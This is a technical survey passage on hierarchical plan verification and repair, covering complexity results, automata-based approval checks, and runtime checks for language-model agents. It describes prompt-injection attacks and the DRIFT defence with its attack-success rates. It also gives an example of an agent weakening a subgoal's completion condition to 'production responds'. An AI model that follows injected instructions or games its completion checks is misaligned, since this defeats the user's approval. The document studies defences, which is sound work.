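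*Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) shows that verification with a library in compact form is EXPTIME-complete in general and PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one step. Fixing the order of steps makes verification polynomial for a library without variables, but doesn't make it easier for the compact form.

The proof uses a task's arguments to represent a computer's memory, with one argument for each cell. Each method replaces the task with a copy in which one cell has changed. When the simulated computation accepts its input, the task becomes a single action. That one-action plan therefore derives from the task only if the computation accepts, and the computation may take exponentially many steps. The derivation can be just as long, so there may be no short evidence that a short plan derives from the task.

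A practical library is unlikely to contain anything like this, and if the number of variables per task and method has a fixed limit, replacing the variables causes only polynomial growth. Methods without steps are common, though. Lauer and colleagues found them in 13 of the 24 totally ordered domains in the 2023 competition and in 3 of the 11 partially ordered ones. A library could also use them to avoid sending a second email.

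### Supplying a witness

The system that repaired the plan often has a record of how it derived the new steps, so it could give that record to the verifier as a witness. The contents of the witness matter, because Behnke and colleagues proved that verification remains NP-complete even if the verifier receives the complete list of method applications.

One reason is that a partially ordered plan needs an executable linearisation, which can be hard to find. But the problem stays NP-complete even when the plan is known to be executable. The verifier can apply the listed methods to obtain a task network, but it must then match the network's steps to the plan's. Repeated action names make this matching hard, as they do with a log.

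The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a large graph contains a copy of a smaller one. It turns each graph into a task network with one step for every node and one for every edge, where each edge's step must come after the steps for the two nodes it joins. All steps have the same name, and extra unordered steps make the two networks the same size. Finding a matching that respects the smaller graph's orderings then amounts to finding the smaller graph inside the larger one.

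Checking becomes polynomial if the witness also identifies each step and gives an executable linearisation. For the six-action plan, it could look like this:

```
order:  4 copy, 5 check, 6 stop, 7 install, 8 start, 9 email

1 BackUp    by (copy, check)           → 4, 5
2 Upgrade   by (stop, install, start)  → 6, 7, 8
3 Announce  by (email)                 → 9
```

A checker then has four things to do:

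1. Confirm that tasks 1, 2 and 3 are the approved ones and that each line uses a method from the approved library.
2. Confirm that every action in the plan comes from exactly one line, and that no line produces an action missing from the plan.
3. Compare the order of the actions with the constraints from the methods and the approved plan. Six actions have only 15 pairs to compare.
4. Simulate the actions, including the unexpected change, and check all preconditions and any goal.

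Höller and colleagues write that verification is polynomial once the decomposition steps are available, and that the 2020 competition required planners to supply them for this reason. This is consistent with the earlier result because the competition's format numbers every action and refers to these numbers in each decomposition, so it includes the matching that the bare list of methods lacks. Togarepi and colleagues also include the decomposition tree in their definition of an HTN solution, along with the set of actions and their orderings.

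The checker doesn't have to trust the program that made the repair, because a false witness fails one of the four tests. In the retry, for example, the extra copy would need a line that produces it, and no combination of methods from the library can supply one.

A failed witness doesn't prove that the plan is invalid, because another decomposition tree might still work. Ruling out every tree requires running a full verifier. If the plan is totally ordered, the completed parsing table shows whether a valid tree exists. For partially ordered plans, there is no known kind of proof of invalidity that is always short and quick to check.

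Producing a witness can be awkward. Höller and colleagues note that planners often transform a problem before solving it and would have to undo those transformations to report the original methods. If another program shortens or rearranges the plan afterwards, the old tree may no longer match it. In that case, a verifier can search for a new tree once and store it, so that every later check takes little computation.

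A witness can still pass all four tests if it reassigns an executed action to another task, for example by moving the corrupt copy to Archive. If the system logged task identifiers during execution, the checker can reject such a witness by making one more comparison per action.

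## Checks that cannot be decided in general, and restrictions that make them decidable

A verifier can always decide whether a complete repaired plan is a solution, though this sometimes takes very long. But a system often has to run other checks before a complete plan exists. After a failure, it may need to check whether any acceptable repair exists, so that if none does, it can ask the person at once instead of searching. If the repair is itself an abstract plan with choices left open, the system needs to check whether every complete plan it could lead to stays within the approval. No program can decide either question for every method library.

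### Whether any repair exists

Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994) that no program can always decide whether an HTN problem has a solution. One way to see why starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle played with tiles that each have one string of letters on the top half and another on the bottom. The aim is to lay tiles in a row, using each as many times as needed, so that the top and bottom read the same.

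| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | bb | b |

Tile 1 followed by tile 2 reads abb on both halves. Finding a matching row is easy for these two tiles, but no program can decide for every set of tiles whether such a row exists.

Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, use grammars based on this puzzle. As a method library, the grammars look like this:

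```
Top    → a Top 1       Bottom → a b Bottom 1
Top    → b b Top 2     Bottom → b Bottom 2
Top    → a 1           Bottom → a b 1
Top    → b b 2         Bottom → b 2
```

Each method adds a tile's letters on the left and its number on the right. For example, Top can produce abb21, the top row followed by the tile numbers in reverse, and Bottom can produce the same string. Top and Bottom can produce the same string only if they use the same row of tiles and that row solves the puzzle.

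The planner must carry out both Top and Bottom, and their actions can interleave. Each symbol from Top becomes a "send" action, and each symbol from Bottom becomes a "confirm" action. Sending the symbol a requires ready to be true, then makes ready false and sent-a true. Confirming a requires sent-a to be true, then makes sent-a false and ready true. Since ready must be true at the start and the end, an executable plan has to alternate between sending a symbol and confirming that same symbol. A plan therefore exists exactly when the tiles have a solution.

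HTN planning is undecidable in general, even when the planner has only finitely many facts and so finitely many states. Classical planning is decidable under the same conditions because a plan that visits the same state twice can skip the loop, so the planner only has to examine plans up to a certain length. Erol and colleagues point out that an HTN plan may have to pass through one state many times, because the tasks still to be done differ on each visit.

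Finding a repair can be as hard as finding a plan. The two problems are the same if no action has run yet. Repair is also undecidable after execution has begun, because we can put a dummy action in front of any of these undecidable problems and treat it as the executed prefix.

The problem is still semi-decidable. A program can list all derivations, shortest first, and check each one, so it eventually finds a repair if there is one. If there is none, it may run forever. A system that has searched for an hour without finding a repair can't tell in general whether to keep searching or stop and ask.

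Studying the library in advance doesn't always help either. Erol and colleagues show that for some fixed libraries with variables, no program can decide, for every initial state and task network, whether a plan exists.

### Requests to change a plan

How hard it is to judge a change depends on how much of the new plan the request specifies. Behnke and colleagues analyse several requests besides ORDER and REORDER, the two about ordering. The examples here start from the network with copy, check, stop, install and start, in which the email can go anywhere in the order.

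| Request | Question | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT-REPLACE | Is the plan still a solution if one given action becomes another? | check becomes export: no | NP-complete |
| ADD | Is it still a solution with one more action of a given name? | a second copy: no | NP-complete |
| REMOVE | Is it still a solution without one given action? | without check: no | NP-complete |
| AVOID-EFFECT | Is it still a solution if an action lacks one of its effects? | check no longer makes backed-up true: yes, because no action needs that fact | NP-complete |
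| ORDER-SOLUTION | Does any solution contain an action named a before one named b? | email before start: yes | semi-decidable |
| FORCE-ORDER | Can at most k edits turn this plan into a solution with a given order? | email before start: yes, with k = 1 | NEXPTIME-complete |

EXACT-REPLACE, ADD and REMOVE specify the changed actions almost completely, so only ordinary verification remains. All three take polynomial time in classical planning. AVOID-EFFECT does not change the derivation, but the system may have to find a new executable order. Behnke and colleagues illustrate it with a rover that carries two chemical kits that measure the same property of a rock. A scientist who suspects that one kit is contaminated asks whether the plan would still work without that kit's reading.

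ORDER-SOLUTION ignores the current plan and asks about all solutions, which makes it as hard as plan existence.

FORCE-ORDER allows four kinds of edit: adding or removing an action, and adding or removing an ordering constraint. It is decidable because k limits the number of edits, but it is NEXPTIME-complete, so the evidence for a yes answer may be exponentially long. The evidence can be this long because k is written as an ordinary number. A twenty-digit k takes up little space but allows enough edits to build an entirely new plan, and the hardness proof relies on such a k.

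Behnke and colleagues suggest that k, the number of edits, could be small in practice, perhaps 10 or less. If k is fixed, a program can guess the edits and verify the result, so the problem drops to NP. If the library and the plan also have a fixed order, verification takes polynomial time, and so does trying every combination of k edits.

Trying every combination can still be slow. Suppose each edit deletes, replaces or inserts one action in the fixed sequence copy, check, stop, install, start, email. With eleven action names, one edit can produce 137 different sequences, none of which can be derived from the approved plan. Moving the email takes two edits, switching to the standby upgrade takes three, and changing both methods takes five. For a plan with 100 actions and a library with 200 action names, there are about 40,000 possible single edits and about 10²³ ways to make five in a row.

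Like a similarity threshold, a small k excludes acceptable repairs that differ a lot from the old plan. A limit on the total number of actions avoids that problem. It is always decidable whether an acceptable repair with at most 50 actions exists, because there are finitely many such plans and a verifier can check each one. If none exists, there may still be a longer acceptable repair.

### Whether a revised plan stays within the approved one

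Plan inclusion holds when the approved plan allows every sequence that the revised plan allows. Checking this is undecidable even if every method has a fixed order, no action has preconditions and both plans use the same library.

We can prove this with the tiles too. Let the revised plan be the single task Top, which allows exactly the strings that correctly list a top row and its tile numbers. Let the approved plan be the task NotBottom, which allows every string except those Bottom allows. The revised plan is included in the approved one exactly when Top and Bottom have no string in common, which is true exactly when the tiles have no solution.

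We still need to show that methods for NotBottom exist. A stack machine can recognise Bottom's strings. It puts each letter on the stack, and when it reaches a tile number, it removes that tile's bottom string from the top. It accepts if every removal matches and the stack is empty at the end. The machine is deterministic, so we can swap its yes and no answers to get a machine for NotBottom. Any language that a stack machine recognises has a context-free grammar, and therefore a fixed-order method library.

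The methods for Top and NotBottom use different abstract task names, so one library can contain both sets. Freezing the library at approval therefore doesn't make inclusion decidable, although it does prevent one kind of cheating.

Simplifying only the revised plan leaves the check undecidable, so the approved plan has to be simple as well. Suppose the revised plan allows every possible string of symbols, which takes one very simple recursive task, and the approved plan allows any string that is missing from Top's strings or from Bottom's. The revised plan is then included in the approved plan exactly when Top and Bottom have no string in common, which is the same undecidable question.

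Repair existence and inclusion are both undecidable, but they differ in which answer a search can confirm. A search can confirm that a repair exists, but it may never confirm that none does. For inclusion, a program can list the sequences of the revised plan and check each against the approved plan. It will eventually find a violation if there is one, but it may run forever if the revised plan is acceptable. Finding no violation after an hour therefore doesn't show that the remaining sequences are acceptable.

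These results concern programs that must work for all libraries. The upgrade allows only 24 sequences, which a computer can compare with another list almost instantly.

### Restrictions on the library

Several restrictions make one or both questions decidable. The complexities in the next table are for libraries without variables. Polynomial memory is enough to solve problems in PSPACE, exponential time is enough for those in EXPTIME, and exponential memory is enough for those in EXPSPACE. Most of the plan-existence figures come from *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015).

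| Restriction | Does a plan exist? | Is inclusion decidable? | What the library can no longer express |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | semi-decidable | no | |
| no recursion | PSPACE-complete with a fixed order, NEXPTIME-complete without | yes | unlimited repetition |
| tail recursion | PSPACE-complete with a fixed order, EXPSPACE-complete without | yes | unlimited obligations that the plan must settle later |
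| fixed order, any recursion | EXPTIME-complete | no | interleaved tasks |
| task insertion | within EXPSPACE | yes | a ban on extra actions |
| no ordering constraints | PSPACE-complete | yes | orderings that don't follow from preconditions |

The results for plan existence also apply to repairs with an executed prefix, because the position-marker translation of a repair problem into a planning problem adds no recursion and preserves fixed orders.

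Variables usually make each problem exponentially harder. With recursion and a fixed order, for example, plan existence rises from EXPTIME to doubly exponential time.

**Forbidding recursion** makes the refinement space finite, so a program can settle both questions by listing every refinement. The list can be enormous. Alford and colleagues describe a chain of tasks in which each task becomes two copies of the next. After thirty steps, one task has become more than a billion actions. Forbidding recursion also limits the number of retries, which may be an advantage for approvals.

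A program can check for recursion in polynomial time by treating the library as a graph and looking for tasks that lead back to each other.

**Tail recursion** allows a task to lead back to itself only through the last step of a method. The retry method (copy, BackUp) qualifies. After each failed copy, the remaining work is again BackUp and whatever follows it, so it doesn't grow. If every failed copy instead needs a later clean-up, as in (copy, BackUp, discard), then ten failures leave ten discard actions waiting, and there is no limit to how many can build up.

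Alford and colleagues prove that tail recursion limits the size of the remaining work. The remaining work can therefore take only finitely many forms, and so can the state of the world. Each combination of the two becomes a state of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Inclusion is therefore also decidable, because a program can decide whether one finite automaton accepts everything that another does.

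The toll library is not tail-recursive, because each toll segment adds a payment after the rest of the trip. The designer could rewrite it so that the driver pays right after each segment, but the library would then no longer describe a city where drivers pay on the way out.

Decidability is easy to lose by accident. Tang and Bercher examine libraries in which each method has at most one abstract task, and that task comes last. Plan existence is then PSPACE-complete for any initial network. It stays PSPACE-complete if some methods put the abstract task first instead, as long as the initial network also has at most one abstract task, placed first or last. If methods may put the task first or last and the initial network is unrestricted, the problem becomes undecidable, even when the initial network contains just two unordered tasks. They also show that plan existence for the whole class of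 tail-recursive libraries becomes undecidable if methods may have a single action after the recursive task, which is where discard goes.

**Fixed order.** If every method and the approved plan put their steps in a complete order, tasks can't interleave, and plan existence becomes decidable with any kind of recursion. A program can decide it by filling in a table that records, for each task and each pair of states, whether the task can lead from the first state to the second. Inclusion stays undecidable, because the proof with Top and NotBottom uses only fixed orders. Höller, Behnke and colleagues show in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* that libraries with fixed orders produce exactly the context-free languages, whether or not actions have preconditions.

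**Task insertion.** If tasks may be inserted, any executable plan that contains a derivable sequence is acceptable. Höller and colleagues build a finite automaton for this condition. For the upgrade, the automaton would track how much of one of the 24 approved sequences has appeared so far and ignore other tasks. Both questions are then decidable, even with recursion and interleaving, but the looser criterion is less useful. For example, a revised plan that adds DeleteOldVersions failed the earlier inclusion test but passes this one, because every sequence it allows still contains an approved sequence.

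**No ordering constraints.** *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated*, by Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, proves that plan existence is PSPACE-complete if neither the methods nor the initial network has ordering constraints. The methods then determine only how often each action occurs. Formulas that use addition and comparison can describe the possible counts, and a program can decide whether one such formula implies another, so inclusion is also decidable.

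The upgrade would lose little under this restriction, because the preconditions in the original table already force the right order within each method. Only the ordering "BackUp before Upgrade" would disappear, and the backed-up precondition for install and switch would restore the part of it that matters.

A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve in practice. Zhang and Bercher, in *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*, study libraries with a single abstract task and two methods. One method removes the task, and the other replaces it with a fixed batch of actions and another copy of the task. If each batch must finish before the next copy begins, plan existence is PSPACE-complete. If the batches may overlap, plan existence is still decidable, but the worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function, which outgrows any fixed tower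 of exponentials. For a task that may be retried, the designer should therefore make each attempt finish before the next begins.

### An approval written as a finite automaton

Deciding inclusion requires a simple approved plan, but the revised plan can be more complicated. If the approved plan is a finite automaton and the revised plan's steps have a fixed order, inclusion is decidable no matter how the revised plan uses recursion.

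The automaton accepts a set A of action sequences. Every sequence of the revised plan is in A exactly when the plan shares no sequence with the complement of A, the set of sequences the automaton rejects. If the automaton has exactly one next state for each action from each state, swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives an automaton for the complement. The sequences that a context-free language shares with the language of a finite automaton also form a context-free language, and a program can decide in polynomial time whether a context-free grammar produces any sequence.

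Suppose a person approves the upgrade on the terms "back up before upgrade, never upload". Three states are enough to track whether the plan keeps these terms. In state 0, no backup exists yet. In state 1, a backup exists. In state X, the plan has broken a rule.

| Current state | check | stop, install, start, install-on-standby, switch | copy, export, encrypt, email, discard | upload, or any action not listed here |
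|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | X | 0 | X |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | X |
| X | X | X | X | X |

The automaton starts in state 0 and accepts a sequence that leaves it in state 0 or 1. It treats the action `check` as the end of the backup. Unlisted actions lead to state X, so a system can't get around the approval by adding a new action such as a disk snapshot.

Now suppose the system proposes a revised plan with three tasks in a fixed order: LocalBackUp, Upgrade, Announce. LocalBackUp has two methods, (copy, check) and (copy, LocalBackUp, discard), so it allows any number of failed copies with a clean-up for each. The revised plan has infinitely many action sequences. A program can still check them all:

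1. For each action, read from the table which state it leads to.
2. For each method, follow its steps from state to state, and record the result for the method's task.
3. Repeat step 2 until it produces nothing new. Recursive methods use the results recorded so far.
4. See whether the whole plan can lead from state 0 to X.

For LocalBackUp, the method (copy, check) leads from 0 to 0 and then to 1. The recursive method then goes from 0 to 0 with copy, from 0 to 1 with the inner LocalBackUp, and from 1 to 1 with discard. It also ends in 1, so there is nothing new to record. The complete results are:

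| Task | Starting in 0 | Starting in 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocalBackUp | 1 | 1 |
| Upgrade | X | 1 |
| Announce | 0 | 1 |
| BackUp, with the upload method | 1 or X | 1 or X |

The revised plan goes from state 0 to state 1 with LocalBackUp and stays in state 1 during Upgrade and Announce. It can't reach X, so all its sequences pass. If it used the ordinary BackUp instead, it could reach X, and the recorded steps leading there would be export, encrypt and upload.

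The automaton has only three states, so a method with two steps has at most 27 combinations to check. The same procedure works partway through execution. The system runs the automaton over the actions already carried out and starts step 4 from the state it has reached. After a failed copy, the automaton is still in state 0, so a second copy is allowed, but an upload requires asking the person. This check covers the whole history without requiring a single decomposition tree for it, so it accepts the harmless retry that the derivation test rejected.

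The automaton enforces only the rules someone put into it, so the empty plan passes. To require an upgrade, we can add a state 2, which the automaton enters from state 1 on install or switch, and accept only sequences that end there. The plan copy, export, check, stop, install, start, email would also pass, although it leaves unencrypted customer records on a shared drive, and we would need more states to exclude it.

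Some approvals, such as the toll rule, require counting without a limit, so no finite automaton can fully express them. An automaton can enforce them only up to a fixed count.

Software can generate these machines from an approved plan that has no recursion, such as the upgrade with its 24 sequences, or from standard phrases such as "x before y" and "never z".

The check is still undecidable when the revised plan is recursive and interleaves tasks. In the tile proof, a finite automaton can check the rule that each "send" must be followed by the matching "confirm". An algorithm that decides whether two interleaved recursive tasks can produce a sequence such an automaton accepts would therefore solve the tile puzzle. The system can avoid this by fixing the revised plan's order before the check and keeping to it afterwards.

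### Conservative tests

The automaton check above ignores the preconditions of actions, so it may reject a plan because of a sequence that could never run. Suppose upload requires the fact link-open, which a firewall keeps false. A revised plan with the ordinary BackUp can never upload anything, but the check still rejects it because of the sequence export, encrypt, upload.

Such a test is conservative: it may reject an acceptable plan, but it never accepts an unacceptable one, at least as far as the model describes the world. In general, a conservative test replaces the revised plan with something larger and the approved plan with something smaller. If P′ is the revised plan and P the approved one, the test looks for sets A and B that are easy to compare and satisfy

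ref(P′) ⊆ A ⊆ B ⊆ ref(P).

If it finds them, P′ is included in P. If it doesn't, P′ may be included anyway.

Ignoring preconditions makes A larger than necessary, but the designer can reduce the error by tracking some facts. Höller and colleagues show that a finite automaton can track all of them, with one state for each combination of facts and one for sequences that have failed. The original upgrade model has 11 facts, which give 2,048 combinations, or about 6,000 states once multiplied by the approval's three. That is manageable, but each further fact doubles the number. Tracking only link-open takes six states and is enough to accept the plan behind the firewall.

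A test can also ignore the revised plan's ordering constraints and use the PSPACE result of Lauer and colleagues, which works for interleaved tasks with any recursion. This test can confirm that a plan obeys "never upload", since that rule is only about which actions occur. It would wrongly reject many plans that obey "back up before upgrade", because without the ordering constraints the upgrade might come first.

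The fastest test compares the two plans as written. If the revised plan has the same tasks as the approved one, keeps all its ordering constraints and uses only methods from the approved library, it is included. This takes very little computation, even for partially ordered recursive libraries, where exact inclusion is undecidable. But the test can easily reject a plan that is included. For example, a revised plan with one new task, Release, whose only method is (copy, check, stop, install, start, email), allows a single sequence, which the person has already approved. The test still rejects the plan because Release isn't an approved task.

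Limiting repetition makes B smaller. If the approved toll library allows any number of segments but B allows at most ten, a revised plan for an eleven-segment trip fails the check even if it includes all eleven payments.

Each false rejection becomes a question to the reviewer. Suppose a system proposes 100 revisions, of which 95 are within the approval, and a conservative test confirms 80 of those. The reviewer gets 20 questions, and 15 of them are unnecessary. A reviewer who keeps answering yes may start to approve without reading, as several of the practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed did with long plans. The reviewer would then also approve the five revisions that needed attention, so a bad plan can be approved even if the test never accepts one.

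The system can remove some of these questions itself. When the automaton check rejects a revised plan, it can produce a sequence that breaks a rule, and the system can simulate that sequence from the current state. If the sequence can't run, the simulation shows which precondition failed (link-open in the firewall example). The system adds this fact to the ones it tracks and repeats the check. If the sequence can run, the system asks the reviewer a specific question, such as whether it may upload the customer records, instead of giving them a whole plan to read.

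## Revised plans in agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model usually has no method library and no table of actions. Its plan is a list of sentences such as "back up the database", and the model decides after each tool call what to do next. If a step fails, the model may rewrite the list or simply do something else. To decide whether the new step still falls under what the user approved, a system needs a substitute for the formal definitions. Some recent systems use another model to judge this, and others check the step against fixed limits or a formal contract.

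### Whether agents follow their plans

Developers sometimes treat an accepted plan as if it described what the agent actually did. Felder and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed the agent would follow the plan and so spent less effort reviewing its code.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan is to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Each run used either this plan or one of seven other settings, which removed the plan, left out reproduction or validation, added regression tests or a summary, put patching before reproduction, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

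Software assigned each action to a phase and computed three scores. Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. Order compliance (POC) is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity (PPF) falls when the run contains phases outside the plan. The overall score is

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

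An agent that navigates, patches and stops scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.63 overall.

Like plan stability, this score measures resemblance. Suppose the phases are BackUp, Upgrade and Announce. A run that drops check still scores 1, because copy alone counts as a backup phase. A run that does the whole backup after the upgrade scores 0.87, and one that adds a single harmless step outside the plan scores 0.91. The score is useful for comparing models, but it can't show whether a particular run stayed within what a person approved.

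The next table gives the average overall score for runs that fixed the bug, followed by the score for runs that didn't:

| Model | Standard plan, repeated every five steps | Without reproduction | Without validation | Patch before reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
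| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

Some of DeepSeek-R1's low scores come from runs that ended early because the model kept producing malformed tool calls. The other models often repeated behavior learned in training. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still reproduced many bugs when the plan left out reproduction. Devstral-small also continued to reproduce bugs before patching them when the plan put patching first.

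Every model fixed fewer bugs when the plan was removed, and repeating the plan raised the number fixed. A bad plan could be worse than none. But departing from the plan didn't always hurt. Liu and colleagues found significantly higher compliance in successful runs only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs were, if anything, slightly more compliant.

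On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, compliance fell by 13% on average, though that average covers only 31 problems. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow plans better. The plans came from SWE-agent's system prompt, so no user had approved them. But SWE-agent doesn't enforce the plan, and a user's approval wouldn't change that. Enforcement requires a check outside the model that compares its actions with the approved plan.

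### Deviations judged by a language model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a comparison in *DRIFT* to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planner model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls and a checklist for their parameters. If the request is "book a flight from Paris to London", a call that books London to New York would fail the checklist. The user supplies only the request and doesn't approve the list or the checklist.

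DRIFT compares every later call with both. If a call departs from the list, DRIFT handles it according to whether a model has labelled the tool as read, write or execute. Calls that only read data pass. For write and execute calls, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intent. If the model judges that it does, the call goes ahead and is added to the expected list. Otherwise, the system asks the user.

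Suppose the user asks an agent to back up the database, upgrade the service and tell the customers, and the planner expects a local copy. The disk is full, so the agent calls upload, which puts the backup on another company's server. The judging model could reasonably approve this, since it is still a backup. But the user didn't say where the backup may go, so the model has to guess whether they care.

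Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, discuss a similar choice, in which an assistant can process records on the user's own machine or through a hosted service. Permission for one doesn't include permission for the other. They also note that Task Shield, a related system, checks whether a call contributes to the user's task, but passing this check doesn't authorize the call. The same is true of DRIFT's judging model.

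The design has two other weaknesses. If the labelling model labels a hosted document converter as read-only because it changes no data, a call to the converter passes without further checks, even though it sends the document to another company. When an accepted deviation joins the expected list, DRIFT compares later calls with a wider standard than it started with, much as a planner does when it adds methods to its own library during a repair.

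Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed list and checklist | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| The same, with a model judging deviations | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
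| The same, with suspicious instructions removed from memory | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed list reduced attacks sharply but prevented many legitimate tasks, especially those that needed three or more tool calls. Allowing judged deviations recovered about three-quarters of the lost tasks but also more than doubled the rate of successful attacks. Removing injected instructions brought that rate back down.

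The benchmark records whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded, but neither result shows whether a user would have accepted the deviations. For example, an agent that backed up the records by uploading them would count as successful if the task only required a backup.

### Submissions checked against approved limits

The user can instead approve limits and leave the plan to the agent. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) did this in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and instruments carry them out. Chemists prepared a plate with 28 small wells to compare ways of making a dye. An agent using the model Claude Opus 5 chose which wells to measure and interpreted the results.

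The agent first drafted limits on the campaign, and a researcher approved them. The limits covered the objective, the quantity to measure, the instrument method, the volume per injection, the number of injections and the allowed wells. After the approval, the agent could reorder or repeat measurements without asking. Conventional software checked every submission before it reached the instrument.

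Under this arrangement, a revised plan is acceptable if every submission it leads to stays within the limits, and it is never compared with an old plan. Retries need no special treatment because each one uses up part of the injection budget.

In the main record of the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Calls |
|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
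| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |

None of these calls involved an unapproved well or method, so the campaign tested the scheduling checks much more than the approved boundaries. The rule against repeated calls is still useful because it stops an agent from resubmitting a failing step forever. The definitions of repair behind SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER don't prevent this. The agent submitted 13 wells during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted almost eight and a half hours.

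The scheme had trouble when the person changed their mind. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections. The researcher did want the change, but the episode shows that the checks depend on who can edit the campaign record. Software for repairs would need a way to amend an approval, because a person is likely to want to change the plan when something fails.

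Liu and colleagues also point out that the checks are operational and don't assess whether a proposed experiment is chemically hazardous. The limits work well here partly because every step is the same kind of measurement on a single instrument. A software upgrade involves more kinds of steps, and their order matters.

### A contract for self-generated subgoals

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the formal criteria. The system it describes checks an agent's new subgoals before they take effect, then checks each action that changes something outside the agent.

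In the main example, an agent has to diagnose a failed deployment. It may select an unreviewed version of the software, and it may direct customer traffic to the selected version, but if it does both, it must record a review in between. A list of permitted actions can't enforce this rule, because directing the traffic is the same action in the safe and unsafe histories. In the unsafe case, the agent also replaces the subgoal's completion condition with an easier one, "production responds".

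#### The root contract and the witness

The user approves a root contract, which contains

- the permitted sequences of effects, L
- the forbidden states
- the condition that must hold at the end
- the resources the agent may use
- the obligations it must discharge, such as a review.

The contract also has an identifier, a version number and an initial state. Text written by the agent has no authority. A model may help draft the contract, but the user or a trusted service must approve the structured version.

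When the agent creates, replaces, delegates or combines subgoals, it must submit a structured description and a witness. Let t be the sequence of effects already carried out and t⁻¹L the ways in which the contract allows t to continue. Let K be everything the parent goal may still do, and K′ everything the plan may do after the change, including work left over from the parent. The checker requires

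K′ ⊆ K ∩ t⁻¹L.

This test is plan inclusion applied to the remaining work. Because the permitted continuations depend on t, the test covers the whole history, as Höller and colleagues' definition of repair does, but it needs no decomposition tree. If the agent invents a new way of doing a task, the change passes this part of the check as long as the contract already permits every resulting sequence.

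The checker also confirms that

- no step in any remaining sequence reaches a forbidden state or breaks a condition that must hold throughout
- the new subgoal uses only resources allowed to its parent and to the root
- no obligation disappears without evidence that the agent has met it
- finishing the new work makes the parent's completion condition true
- the witness matches the current contract, policy, state and set of subgoals.

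The checker returns one of four answers. Only "allow" activates the change and lets the agent go ahead. "Deny" means that the checker found a violation, "indeterminate" means that it couldn't decide, and "reauthorize" means that the witness is out of date.

The system runs a separate check before each external effect. The agent reserves the effect, and the system carries it out only if the witness is still current. If the policy changes between the reservation and the action, the reservation becomes invalid.

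#### The upgrade under a contract

Suppose the contract permits the upgrade's 24 sequences and lists the standby server as a resource. Copy and check have run, and Upgrade is the active subgoal when the service hangs. Observing the hang makes all existing witnesses out of date and suspends the agent. The agent cancels the Upgrade subgoal and proposes replacing it with install-on-standby and switch.

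The replacement and the unsent email allow only sequences that the contract permits after the copy and check steps, so the change passes the sequence test. If the contract also requires the service to be running at the end, the checker rejects the change.

Zhu and Wang describe the same behaviour for coding agents. A debugging contract might allow reading the code, editing a test and running programs in a sandbox, but exclude deployment, credentials and customer traffic. If the agent invents a subgoal to fix the problem, it can change its method without gaining permission for anything the contract excludes.

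The contract also covers much of what a side-effect profile would. Its conditions apply at every step, so the unencrypted file that exists between export and encrypt would violate a rule against plaintext.

Whether the agent can retry an action depends on how the failure appears. If copy reports an error, the system records the failure but doesn't add copy to the history, so the agent can try again. If copy reports success and the file later proves corrupt, the copy stays in the history. The agent can then copy the file again only if the contract permits a sequence with two copies. If the agent instead resends a request that has already succeeded, the system returns the old receipt and doesn't run the action again. This would prevent a second email to customers when the confirmation of the first goes missing, provided the system had recorded the first email.

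#### The results

Zhu and Wang prove that an agent's effects stay within the permitted sequences and never cause a forbidden state if every relevant effect passes through the system, the model of those effects is accurate and the updates happen in the right order. They also prove that if the root task closes, the required condition holds. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will finish. An agent can cancel all its remaining subgoals, since that only removes effects, but cancelled work doesn't count as completed. An empty plan therefore can't close the root task as a success, even though it passes a plain inclusion test.

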